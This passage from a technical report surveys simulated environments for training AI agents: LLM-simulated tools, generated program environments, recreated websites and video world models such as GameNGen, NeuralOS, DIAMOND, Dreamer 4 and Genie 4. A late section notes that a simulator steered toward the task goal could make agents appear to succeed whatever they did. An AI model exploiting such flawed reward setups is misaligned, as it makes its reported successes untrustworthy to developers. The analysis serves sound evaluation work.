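None of these studies applied the same disturbances to a learned simulator and to real software, and the Qwen team did not disturb its live search engine. This comparison would be fairly simple to run. A program could cut every real search result to a few words, so that the agent had to open pages, and the team could then train both agents on questions that neither could answer from memory. If the agent trained on live search also reached an item F1 of about 50, the simulator's advantage would have come from the shortened results.

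Existing results are not enough to answer the question. On MCPMark, control instructions added 9.2 points to the result of simulated training, while disturbances added only 0.5 to 3 points in Chen, Cai and colleagues' normal tests. But the agents and tests were different, and the simulator without control instructions was a weak starting point. Some of the 9.2 points may have come from correcting that simulator's mistakes, which real software would not have made.

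To deliberately cause faults in real software, the developer must also be able to run and reset it. For a hospital's private record system, a learned simulator may be the only way for an agent to practise both normal work and rare failures, but the developer would then have no real responses to check the simulator against.

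## Is it better to have a language model write the environment as a program?

Instead of predicting every response, a language model can write the simulator once, as an ordinary program, and a computer can then run it. For the kettle shop, the most important function might be:

```
def place_order(user, item):
    if stock[item] == 0:
        return "Out of stock"
    if balance[user] < price[item]:
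        return "Not enough credit"
    stock[item] -= 1
    balance[user] -= price[item]
    orders.append((user, item))
    return "Order confirmed"
```

When the shop is a program, a $25 purchase reduces a $60 balance to $35, and the balance stays at $35 however many pages the agent opens before checking it. To reset the shop, the developer restores a saved copy of the data. A second program can grade the attempt by checking whether the list of orders has gained exactly one blue kettle.

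The function also has a bug, since it doesn't require an address. A language model simulating the shop might accept an order without one on some attempts and refuse it on others, while this program accepts it every time. But a programmer who notices the bug can fix it with two more lines.

### Writing a thousand applications

People have written such environments by hand for years, but slowly. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench has only three. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, automated the work and produced 1,000. GPT-5 builds each one in five steps:

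1. **Scenario.** Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model invents applications such as shops, banking apps and clinic schedulers. A filter removes those that mainly display information, such as news sites, because the agent should practise changing records.
2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten tasks for each application. The agent must be able to complete them through tool calls, and they assume that the user has already logged in.
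3. **Database.** The model designs the tables that the tasks require and fills them with sample records. A task to cancel an order, for example, needs an order to cancel.
4. **Tools.** The model specifies the functions that read and change the database, then writes them in Python. The agent calls them through MCP.
5. **Checker.** For each task, the model writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt.

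If the generated code fails to run, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments costs about $57. The environments have no pages or buttons, so an agent learns to use tools in them but not to click through a website.

GPT-5 decides the reward after reading the checker's findings and a transcript of the attempt. It gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. In one attempt, a misleading error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong copy. The later tool calls all succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the intended event had not changed in the database. In another attempt, the agent succeeded although the database looked the same before and after, so a strict checker would have marked it as a failure.

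### The same tools, with GPT-5 writing the responses

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in 526 of the environments. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 making up the tools' responses. The tests were BFCLv3, which covers many kinds of function call, τ²-bench, and MCP-Universe, which uses real MCP servers. The scores, in percent, were:

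| Agent | Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| | GPT-5 simulation | 55.5 | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| | Programs | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| | GPT-5 simulation | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
| | Programs | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| | GPT-5 simulation | 67.7 | 31.4 | 10.6 |
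| | Programs | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Agents that practised in the programs did better in all nine comparisons, although on MCP-Universe the difference was only one, nine and three tasks out of 179. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to the programs' consistent state. If they are right, the lead should be largest on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks, where earlier actions affect later ones. But on those tasks, agents that practised in the programs scored only 0.2 and 3.1 points higher for the two smaller models, and 0.5 points lower for the largest. Most of the BFCLv3 lead came from other categories.

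Better grading may explain more of the difference. In a separate experiment, the agents practised in the programs, but the judge was given only the transcript, without the checker's findings. These agents did about as well as those that practised in the GPT-5 simulation, with four scores higher, four lower and one equal. A simulation has no database to inspect, so its judge presumably had to rely on the transcript too. Grading by the checker alone also worked less well than combining it with the judge. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 60.0% on BFCLv3 with the checker alone and 65.9% with both.

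The programs also need far less computation. Each training step involved 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns, so simulating the responses with GPT-5 could take about 20,000 calls per step. The programs respond without calling a model, and grading a step's attempts cost about $1.80. Starting 1,024 copies takes time, so the team prepared the next batch while the agent's weights were updating.

This comparison used a general-purpose model as the simulator and did not test the programs against a simulator trained on recordings, such as Qwen-AgentWorld. Agents have learned more from simulators of that kind than from general-purpose models.

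### Who checks the program?

Code that runs without crashing can still do the wrong thing. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the Agent World Model environments, it found bugs in 74 of them and judged that these made 14% of the tasks impossible. Many of the bugs involved unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. In training, about 4% of attempts ran into an environment error.

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested their environments before using them. Language models read existing collections of agent tasks, inferred what kind of software each task needed, and wrote it as a Python program. A testing model then called each program's tools 100 times, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, such as trying to delete a file that didn't exist. A checking model read the code, the response and the change in state, and judged whether the tool had behaved correctly. The team kept the 191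 environments that passed at least 85% of these tests. Each environment cost about a dollar, three quarters of which went to testing. Because such programs give exact responses, they can also test language-model simulators, and EnvSimBench uses them for this.

EnvScaler grades attempts entirely with code. A language model breaks each task into conditions and writes a function to check each condition against the final state. The reward is the share of conditions met, so an agent that buys the right kettle but sends it to the wrong address might get 0.5.

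Testing tools one call at a time doesn't show that a whole task can be completed. In the GPT-5.1 review, EnvScaler's environments averaged 1.8 bugs each, compared with 4.1 for Agent World Model's, but bugs still blocked 57% of EnvScaler's tasks. Agent World Model's developers ran this review and used a language model as the judge, so the exact figures deserve some caution. AutoWebWorld, described in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), avoids the problem by writing each website as a finite state machine, a complete list of states and the actions that connect them. A program can then search for a route to the goal before any agent attempts the task.

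In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) copied real websites instead of inventing applications. Their system, VeriEnv, gives a coding agent screenshots of a site. The agent writes the pages, the server and the database, then clicks through the copy in a browser and repairs what doesn't work. Building a site and generating its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average. The paper reports 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, although the training experiments on unfamiliar sites used 97 of the copies. In an analysis of 136 sites, VeriEnv failed on 39, often because it didn't produce a working script to start the server.

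In one VeriEnv task, the agent must find the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. A language model writes the task along with a short program that looks up the answer in the copied site's database. Running the program shows whether the task has an answer. The agent must later give the same answer, so no language model grades the attempt.

But an exact check can still be wrong. Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 cases and found that 90% of the tasks were possible, but that the checker graded only 76% correctly. The most common cause of grading errors was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data. If the cheapest kettle changes after a reset, the checker still uses the old answer and rejects the right one. Running the lookup program again after each reset fixes this.

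Apple's *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) generates whole simulated phones and desktops. It starts with basic versions of four operating systems, which coding agents wrote as web pages and people checked. For each skill, such as paying in a store app, a coding agent adapts one of these systems, writes tasks for it and revises both until the tasks are solvable. The agent in training sees screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. In MintAct's usual RL method, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judges whether an attempt succeeded, so an environment written in code isn't necessarily graded by code.

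These imitation devices run in a browser, and the training cluster can host thousands of them. Each copy of the real desktop environment the team used gets 10 processor cores and 40 GB of memory.

### From generated programs to real software

EnvScaler's agents first learned to copy a stronger model's attempts and then trained with RL. Qwen3-8B rose from 28.9% to 41.9% on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks and from 38.2% to 44.8% on Tau-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on either the half of the environments most similar to BFCLv3's or the half least similar. The results were nearly the same, which suggests that the agents learned general habits of tool use. However, in the Agent World Model tests, the 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler agent scored highest on τ²-bench, at 39.4%, but got only 36.8% on the whole of BFCLv3, compared with 53.8% for the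 untrained model.

VeriEnv provides more direct evidence about websites. Its agents attempted tasks in the copies and then trained on the attempts that passed the checks. The team left out any site that appeared in the tests. On WebArena-Lite, Qwen3-4B went from 13 to 23 successes out of 165, and Llama-3.2-3B from 5 to 21. On 220 tasks on live websites, Qwen3-4B rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and Llama-3.2-3B from 11.4% to 24.5%. Training in the copies therefore helped the agents on real sites they had never practised on. Copies may not be the only way to achieve these gains, since training Llama-3.2-3B on a large collection of existing recordings, some of which overlapped with the test, gave 24.1%.

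The MintAct experiments show when generated environments stop helping. All of the agents in this table started from Qwen3-VL-8B, and the scores are success rates in percent:

| Training | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified | iOSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 33.9 | 2.3 |
| RL in generated environments | 60.3 | 38.6 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8 | 42.6 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL in generated environments | 59.8 | 39.4 | 22.3 |
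| Fine-tuning, then RL in AndroidWorld and OSWorld | 66.7 | 48.3 | 24.8 |

Practising on imitation devices helped the untrained agent on all three tests. The fine-tuned agent had already learned from rollouts in AndroidWorld and OSWorld, and the same practice made it worse on both. It improved on the iPhone tasks of iOSWorld, for which it had no real training data. Gao and colleagues conclude that generated environments are most useful where real data is scarce. But RL in the real Android and desktop environments helped even more on the iPhone tasks, although it included no iPhone. Practice on a real, related device may therefore help more than practice on an imitation of the target device.

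### Storing the state and generating the responses

A simulator can also combine the two methods by having a program store the state and a language model write what the agent sees. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, built one for software that developers have recordings of but can no longer run. In their system, Trace2Env, a language model turns the recordings into a "worldbook" that lists the possible actions, the variables to track, the rules that seem to hold and examples of real responses.

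For each action, the simulator looks up the relevant entries and proposes a response and a list of changes to the state. For "Place order", it might propose a confirmation page, a balance of $35 and a stock count of 2. A program tries the changes on a copy of the state, checks them against the worldbook's rules and saves them if they pass. The account page can then show the $35 from the stored state. That balance can still be wrong, because the program only detects errors that break a known rule.

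In a test of Trace2Env, an agent attempted 100 household tasks in a simulated ALFWorld, and its actions were then replayed in the real one. With a simulator that had only a prompt, the agent succeeded in 97% of tasks in simulation but only 3% on replay. With Trace2Env, the rates were 88% and 85%. In one task, the agent used the command "put", which the real ALFWorld doesn't support. The prompted simulator accepted it and kept the rest of the session consistent with that mistake. Trace2Env left the object where it was, and the agent then found the correct command, "move".

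The worldbook's information about the environment may have helped more than the stored state. In tests of single responses in seven other environments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.5 out of 100 with only a prompt, 70.8 with the state-keeping program, 74.4 with the worldbook in its prompt and 75.9 with the full system. These tests gave the simulator the correct history each time, so they probably understate the value of stored state in a long session. Long and colleagues leave training agents in Trace2Env to future work.

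Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Code2World*, use code only to draw the screen. Their model takes a phone screenshot, the user's goal and an action, and writes the next screen as HTML, which a browser then draws. This keeps the text sharp, which is difficult for models that generate images directly. They trained the model on more than 80,000 examples, for which GPT-5 rewrote real screenshots as HTML. They then used RL to reward predictions that, once drawn, resembled the real next screen and made sense as a result of the action. Koh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, take the same approach.

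The HTML describes a single screen and contains no function that subtracts $25. Code2World is therefore still a neural simulator and, like DynaWeb's, loses any balance that isn't visible on the current screen. Zheng and colleagues use it to help agents choose actions, and report a 9.5% gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AndroidWorld.

### When the rules are known

Li and colleagues recommend code when the rules are fixed and a programmer could write them down, and a language model as the simulator when the rules are open-ended. A program is the better default for a checkout, a calendar or a bank transfer, because it costs about a dollar, resets exactly and has a database the grader can inspect. A language model is a better fit for a search engine, because no one can write a page in advance for every possible query. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EnvScaler offers little support for web search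 and doesn't reproduce slow responses or network problems.

A program also contains only the rules that its author knew. A coding agent that works from screenshots has to guess a shop's coupon rule, but a neural simulator can learn the rule if its recordings show it. Many real applications also mix content that follows fixed rules with content that doesn't. A shop's stock and payments follow fixed rules, but its customer reviews can contain almost anything. The Qwen team already divided its invented worlds this way, with a database for the facts and a language model for the web pages.

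## How do video models simulate games and desktops, and can agents learn in them?

A video model imitates a game or a desktop by drawing the screen that would follow each key press or mouse movement. It learns from recordings of the screen, so nobody has to write down the software's rules or turn its display into text. The newest models generate worlds that people can explore in real time, but they lose track of things that are out of view, and their errors build up as they run. Agents that practised in such models have still done well in real Atari games and in Minecraft. There is less evidence that agents can learn in general world generators such as Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which can draw almost any scene but doesn't imitate a particular game.

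### One frame at a time

GameNGen, a simulator of the 1993 shooting game Doom, shows how most of these models work. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, describe how they built it from Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. They removed the text input and supplied past frames and key presses instead. The simulator then repeats five steps:

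1. **Compress.** An encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers. A frame of 320 by 256 pixels shrinks from 245,760 colour values to 5,120 numbers.
2. **Gather the context.** The model receives the last 64 compressed frames and the last 64 actions. At 20 frames per second, that covers 3.2 seconds.
3. **Generate.** The model starts from random noise and removes it in four rounds, using the context as a guide, until a new compressed frame remains. Models that work this way are called diffusion models.
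4. **Display.** A decoder turns the compressed frame back into a picture for the player.
5. **Feed back.** The new frame joins the context, the oldest frame drops out, and the loop starts again with the next key press.

With $\hat z$ for a generated frame in compressed form and $a$ for an action, steps 2 and 3 amount to:

$$\hat z_{t+1} \sim p\big(z_{t+1} \mid \hat z_{t-63}, \ldots, \hat z_t;\ a_{t-63}, \ldots, a_t\big)$$

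The Doom simulator generates each frame in four rounds of noise removal. Each round takes 10 milliseconds on one of Google's TPU chips, and the encoder and decoder add another 10 per frame, which gives 20 frames per second. Image generators usually need dozens of rounds. Valevski and colleagues suggest that four are enough here because Doom has a limited range of images and the previous frames determine most of the next one.

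The recordings came from an agent that learned to play the real game by RL. The team kept all of its play, from its first random moves to its most skilled, and trained the simulator on 70 million frames of it. A second simulator, trained only on random play, did surprisingly well near the start of each level but much worse at middle distances from it, which suggests that random play had seldom reached those areas.

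### Why errors build up

The model is trained with 64 real frames in its context, but during play its own frames replace them, and after 3.2 seconds no real frame is left. If the model makes each frame 1% brighter than the one before, the picture is 82% brighter than it should be after 60 frames. The real error may grow even faster, because the model was never trained on frames that bright and has not learned what should follow them.

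Valevski and colleagues found that even when the player stood still and nothing in the scene should have changed, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, or little more than a second. SimPLe had the same problem and avoided it by stopping after 50 frames, which is too short for a game that somebody wants to play for several minutes.

Their remedy was to damage the context on purpose. In simplified form, each past frame $z_i$ in a training example becomes:

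$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \alpha\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \alpha \sim \text{Uniform}(0,\ 0.7)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and α sets its strength. The model must still produce the clean next frame, so it learns to correct flaws in its input frames instead of copying them. It also receives α as an input, so it can learn to rely less on the old frames when they are very noisy. During play, the model's own errors replace the noise. The simulator trained this way ran for many minutes without the picture breaking down, whereas without this training the generated frames diverged rapidly from the real ones after 10 to 20 steps.

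This fixes errors that make a frame look wrong, but a realistic frame can still differ from what the real game would show. When Valevski and colleagues gave GameNGen the same key presses as the real game, the two often diverged after a few steps, mainly because the player moved at slightly different speeds in each. GameNGen still showed a convincing Doom corridor, but from a different position than in the real game.

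People judging short clips had trouble telling the simulator from the real game. Ten raters shown clips of both picked out the real game 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But the developers, who knew the simulator's weaknesses, could often recognise the real game within seconds. An agent that practises for millions of steps is better placed than either group to discover where the simulator differs from the game.

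### Three seconds of memory

Doom shows some facts, such as the player's health and ammunition, in every frame. GameNGen can copy these from frame to frame, so it keeps them for much longer than 3.2 seconds. It has to infer whatever the screen doesn't show. If the player leaves a room and returns, the model may infer from the health and ammunition whether the enemies there are dead. These inferences can be wrong. When the player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may draw an enemy, because the agent in the recordings usually fired when an enemy was there.

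Giving the model more past frames hardly improved its predictions. Valevski and colleagues measured in decibels how closely predicted frames matched real ones, with higher scores being better. Going from one past frame to two raised the score from 20.9 to 22.0, but going from two to 64 raised it only to 22.4. Most frames can be predicted from the last few, so an average over all frames barely reflects the rare moments that depend on earlier ones, such as when the player opens a door and something should be behind it.

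Willison reports in *Genie 2* that Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft from late 2024, forgot the player's location whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, and then created a new world. A frame full of blue sky has no information the model could use to reconstruct the landscape.

The shop from the earlier examples would be harder to simulate than Doom, because it doesn't keep the account balance on the screen the way Doom keeps health and ammunition there.

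### Learning the controls from unlabelled video

GameNGen's recordings include every key press because its developers ran the game themselves. Far more gameplay video is available online, but hardly any of it shows which buttons the players pressed. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) made this video usable by having a model infer the missing actions.

Their method trains two networks together. An encoder E looks at the frames up to the present and at the next frame, then describes the change with one of eight codes. A decoder D sees the past frames and the codes, but not the next frame, and has to reconstruct it:

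$$a_t = E(x_1, \ldots, x_{t+1}) \in \{0, 1, \ldots, 7\}, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = D(x_1, \ldots, x_t;\ a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

Suppose a character stands at the edge of a platform in one frame and is in the air in the next. The decoder can reproduce the background from the past frames, but those frames don't show whether the character then walked, stood still or jumped. The encoder therefore helps most by sending a code that comes to mean "jump". With thousands of codes, the encoder could describe the next frame in much more detail, and the codes would no longer correspond to a few simple controls.

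A separate, much larger network then learns to predict the next frame from the past frames and the codes. A person playing picks a code by number, from 0 to 7, so the encoder is no longer needed. The numbers aren't labeled, so the player has to try them to find out what they do, but each one has much the same effect in different scenes. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller.

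Genie was trained on 6.8 million clips of two-dimensional platform games, about 30,000 hours of play, filtered from 55 million clips. The model has 11 billion parameters and can turn a photograph or a childlike sketch into a playable environment. Its memory is even shorter than GameNGen's because it trained on 1.6-second sequences (16 frames at 10 frames per second).

The codes capture whatever the past frames don't predict, which isn't always the player's decision. If an enemy turns round unpredictably, a code could represent that too. Eight codes are also far too few for a desktop. A mouse pointer on a screen of 512 by 384 pixels can be in 196,608 places, and a difference of ten pixels may determine whether the user saves a file or deletes it.

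### NeuralOS: drawing a desktop

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a video model for a screen of that size. It imitates a simplified Ubuntu operating system with four applications: a file browser, a wastebasket, a terminal and the Firefox web browser. At each step, it receives the pointer's position and the mouse buttons and keys being pressed, then draws the next frame.

A desktop differs from Doom in two ways that affect the simulator's design. Much of its state is hidden, since one window can cover another, and its responses can be slow. Firefox may take 30 frames to open (two seconds at 15 frames per second), and the screen barely changes in that time. If the model's input covers only a few recent frames, the click could drop out of it before the window appears.

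NeuralOS therefore separates memory from drawing. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary of what has happened, updating it at every step, and a diffusion model draws the screen from that summary. The recurrent network has 2.2 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the diffusion model. The computation per frame stays the same however long the session lasts, whereas GameNGen would have to process more frames to remember more. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, so the network has to learn what to keep.

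The pointer needed special treatment. NeuralOS works on a compressed screen in which each cell stands for 8 by 8 pixels, so a cell number alone is too coarse. Rivard and colleagues marked the position with a soft spot of light instead:

$$M(i,j) = \exp\left(-\frac{(i - x/8)^2 + (j - y/8)^2}{2}\right)$$

For a pointer at pixel (100, 60), the centre of the spot is at (12.5, 7.5), halfway between cells. The four nearest cells all get the value 0.78, and the model can use these equal values to locate the pointer at the midpoint of the four cells. Without the map, NeuralOS often drew the pointer hundreds of pixels from its correct position.

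To limit the build-up of errors, the team sometimes replaced the latest real frame in a training example with one that NeuralOS had generated. This method trains the model on its actual mistakes, which GameNGen's random noise only approximates. It takes more computation because the model has to generate frames during training.

NeuralOS also wrongly learned from its recordings that moving the pointer to a window's close button closes the window, even without a click. The recordings came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can operate a computer. It had explored the desktop purposefully and rarely moved the pointer to a close button without clicking. The team corrected the error by adding 120,000 recordings of random mouse and keyboard input to the 2,000 from Claude. Each recording lasts 30 seconds, for a total of about 1,000 hours. An agent trained in the uncorrected version could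 have learned to close windows by pointing at the close button, which doesn't work on the real desktop.

NeuralOS draws menus and windows well and predicts when applications open, but Rivard and colleagues acknowledge that it can't follow detailed keyboard input precisely. This limitation rules out much of what an office agent does, such as typing an address into a form or a command into the terminal. They suggest it as a safe place to train computer-use agents, but in their own experiments they used an agent only to collect recordings.

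The more recent *StateCraft* keeps a stored description of the interface and uses it to guide a video model, instead of relying on the pixels to preserve the state. This suits software better, because a balance of $35 stored as text can't change to $36 as the video model redraws the screen. For most office tasks, the text simulators described earlier avoid the problem by never drawing the screen. Video has a clearer advantage for games and for programs whose content is visual, such as drawing tools or maps.

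### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

The later Genie models generate three-dimensional worlds rather than platform games. In December, Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of unlimited environments for training and testing agents. It turns one image into a world that a person or an agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse, and it can remember some parts that are out of view.

Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and was the first of the series to respond in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that it runs at 24 frames per second in 720p and that its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes. The model can use information from up to a minute earlier, so trees beside a building look the same when the player turns away and back. The company did not give the model a three-dimensional map, which some other methods use, and says this consistency emerged from training.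 Users can also type instructions during play, for example to change the weather or add a character.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement, and Gemini models help to steer it (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a request for a complicated event into smaller steps, tracks the scene as Genie 4 draws it, and adjusts the remaining steps if the user changes something. A second model, Gemini Omni, helps keep the world's appearance and behaviour realistic.

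Genie 4 first went to selected testers. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for some paying subscribers. A day later, Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) announced access for software developers at 720p, so outside researchers can now try to connect their own agents to it.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, but Gangwar reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. That comparison probably refers to the public version of Genie 3, since the company had originally described Genie 3 as supporting a few minutes. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced the public version in January with a limit of 60 seconds. Google has since extended those public sessions to three minutes, according to AlternativeTo's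 *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026). By the company's own figures, Genie 4 is more realistic than its predecessor but doesn't run for longer.

Google DeepMind also warns that details and objects can change over time, especially in long sessions, after several complicated instructions or when the user moves around. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected examples that viewers noticed in the company's demonstrations. A castle tower changed from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the prompt specified that he had none. These are scattered observations of shortened clips, so they show what kind of error occurs but not how often.

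How much such an error matters to an agent depends on the task. A tower that changes shape makes no difference to an agent learning to walk round obstacles. But if the agent uses the tower as a landmark to find its way home, the error makes the task impossible, and RL then penalises an agent that remembered the tower correctly.

Two other limits matter for websites and office software. Genie 4 often produces readable text only when the prompt contains that text, so it could not invent a page of search results with names and prices. Minute-long sessions are too short for many tasks, although an agent could practise these tasks in parts if each session began from a different image.

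### Acting, improving and carrying over

An agent that finds its way to a red door in a generated world may only be using skills it already had. To show that practice in that world improved the agent, researchers have to compare its results before and after. They have to make this comparison in the real game to show that the new skill is useful there, because the improvement may depend on the simulator's peculiarities, such as enemies that appear when the player shoots.

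Training agents in a video model is practical only if the model can generate enough experience with a reasonable amount of time and computing power. The agent that supplied GameNGen's recordings took 50 million steps in the real Doom. At one frame per step, a single copy of GameNGen running at 20 frames per second would need 29 days to generate as many. Real time is fast enough for a human player but slow for RL, and the original Doom runs on almost any computer. Earlier versions of Dreamer avoided the computation needed to draw frames by simulating in a compressed code.

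### DIAMOND: two hours of real play

DIAMOND, an agent for Atari games, practises on generated frames and has performed well in the real games. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) trained it using the Dyna loop, with a diffusion model as the simulator. The agent takes a total of 100,000 real steps in the games, about two hours of play. The model generates each frame from the last four frames and actions, in only three denoising steps.

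Across 26 games, the agent's mean score was 1.46, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. With about the same amount of real play, SimPLe averaged 0.33 and DreamerV3 1.10. The agent learned entirely inside the model but was scored in the real games, so what it learned in the simulator transferred. The mean somewhat overstates its typical performance because a few games had very high scores. It beat the human score in 11 of the 26 games.

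Alonso and colleagues attribute DIAMOND's lead to its more accurate small visual details. They compared it with IRIS, an earlier simulator that compresses each frame into a short list of tokens. In the game Asterix, IRIS sometimes drew an enemy, turned it into a reward in the next frame and then turned it back. An agent can't learn which objects to touch if enemies and rewards keep switching. DIAMOND drew each consistently, even though only a few pixels distinguish them.

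DIAMOND shows that an agent can learn a game from generated frames, but not that generating them is the best use of limited real play. BBF, a 2023 algorithm that learns only from real play, had already scored higher with the same 100,000 steps, or about two hours.

Valevski and colleagues mention that the same team later applied its method to a modern shooting game, Counter-Strike, training on 95 hours of human play. People can play in the resulting simulation, which is evidence of how well the model draws the game but not of whether agents can learn in it.

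### Dreamer 4: diamonds from recordings

DIAMOND could correct its simulator with fresh play, whereas Dreamer 4 had only a fixed set of recordings. They contained 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse movements and key presses. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes three stages of training:

1. A video model learns to predict the next frame from past frames and actions.
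2. The same network learns to copy the players' actions and to predict rewards for achievements such as collecting wood.
3. The agent practises by RL inside the video model, whose weights no longer change.

Unlike Genie, the model learned from recorded actions, but it needed few of them. With action labels for only about 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it followed the controls nearly as well as with labels for all of them. This approach is more practical than GameNGen's complete recordings or Genie's guessed controls for programs with plenty of video but few records of users' actions.

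Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions, or about 17 minutes of play, while the model's memory covers less than ten seconds. The task is still possible because the agent doesn't have to imagine all 17 minutes in one rollout. It starts imagined rollouts from moments throughout the recordings, including late ones in which the player already has good tools, and uses an estimate of future reward to account for what happens after each rollout ends. Minecraft also displays the items a player is holding, as Doom displays ammunition, so the model doesn't have to remember them.

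The agent then played the real game for the first time. In 1,000 one-hour attempts, it made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%, a low rate by human standards. But practice in the model led to better results in the real game than copying the recordings alone, especially for the later and harder items. This comparison separates the benefit of the simulator from that of the recordings, which many of the web experiments did not do.

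DreamerV3 also found diamonds, but it learned by practising in the real game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4's approach is more relevant to software on which an agent must not experiment. A company could record its employees using a payment system, train a simulator on the recordings and let an agent practise in it without sending any payments. But without practice in the real system, the simulator's mistakes would go uncorrected until the agent was put to work.

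### SIMA 2 in generated worlds

DIAMOND and Dreamer 4 each learned in a simulator of the game they were tested on. Google DeepMind's plan for Genie is more ambitious. An agent would practise in many invented worlds and get better at games in general.

The company first checked that its agents could operate in generated worlds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed a version of SIMA, an agent that plays three-dimensional games with a keyboard and mouse, in worlds generated by Genie 3. They gave it goals, which it pursued by sending movement commands. Genie 3 received the commands but not the goals, so it could not use the goals to generate a convenient result. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe the exercise as a test of compatibility for future training, and the agent's range of actions was narrow. It could walk up to an object, for example, but many other changes to the world were possible only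 through typed instructions that the agent did not control.

Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2 in November 2025. It is built on Gemini and can reason about instructions before acting. It learned from recordings of people playing commercial games, and it could also orient itself and follow instructions in unfamiliar worlds generated by Genie 3. This is evidence that skills can carry over from games to generated worlds, but transfer in the opposite direction is what matters for training.

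SIMA 2 can also learn from its own attempts. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another grades the results, and the graded attempts become training data for the next version of the agent. Google DeepMind reports that this worked in games new to the agent and that it used the same process in Genie worlds. The results in games are good evidence of self-improvement, but in those games an engine kept track of the state. In a Genie world, a model also generates the scene, so a grader given only the picture would count a goal as reached even if Genie had drawn it that way by mistake.

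A direct test would measure SIMA 2 in a commercial game it has not played, let it practise only in Genie worlds, and measure it again in the same game. For comparison, a second copy would need the same amount of practice in ordinary games, because any further training might help.

Genie 4 has not yet produced such a result. Google DeepMind's page lists teaching new skills to agents like SIMA as a future application. It also shows an early robot experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This tests whether the plan makes sense as a sequence of events, but a caption such as "the robot picks up the cup" already states that the step succeeds, whereas a real robot has to send commands to its joints and its fingers may slip.

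The same problem could arise when training a game agent. Gemini's guidance makes requested events happen, which is what a filmmaker wants from Genie 4. But if a developer included the agent's task in the request, Gemini might steer the world towards success whatever the agent did. Keeping the goal out of the simulator's prompt, as in the Genie 3 experiment, avoids this. A developer could still use Gemini to add difficulties, such as a sudden storm or a blocked path, much as the Qwen team used written instructions to do this in its text simulator.

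## Can predicting the environment help an agent decide as well as practise?

During a task, an agent can use a simulator to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the best one. This helped agents on websites, but each task took two to three times as long. Developers can also train the agent itself to predict the effects of its actions. This usually made agents better at acting, but most of the methods still need recordings of real software.

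### Comparing clicks before making one

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, uses a simulator at every step. Suppose the agent is at the checkout with a $25 kettle, and the user wants it to use a coupon. WebDreamer then goes through four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model suggests several actions, such as "Place order", "Apply coupon" and "Returns policy". It then drops those that are clearly irrelevant, here the last one.
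2. **Simulate.** For each remaining action, a language model briefly describes what would change. "Place order" leads to a confirmation at the full price, and "Apply coupon" lowers the total to $20.
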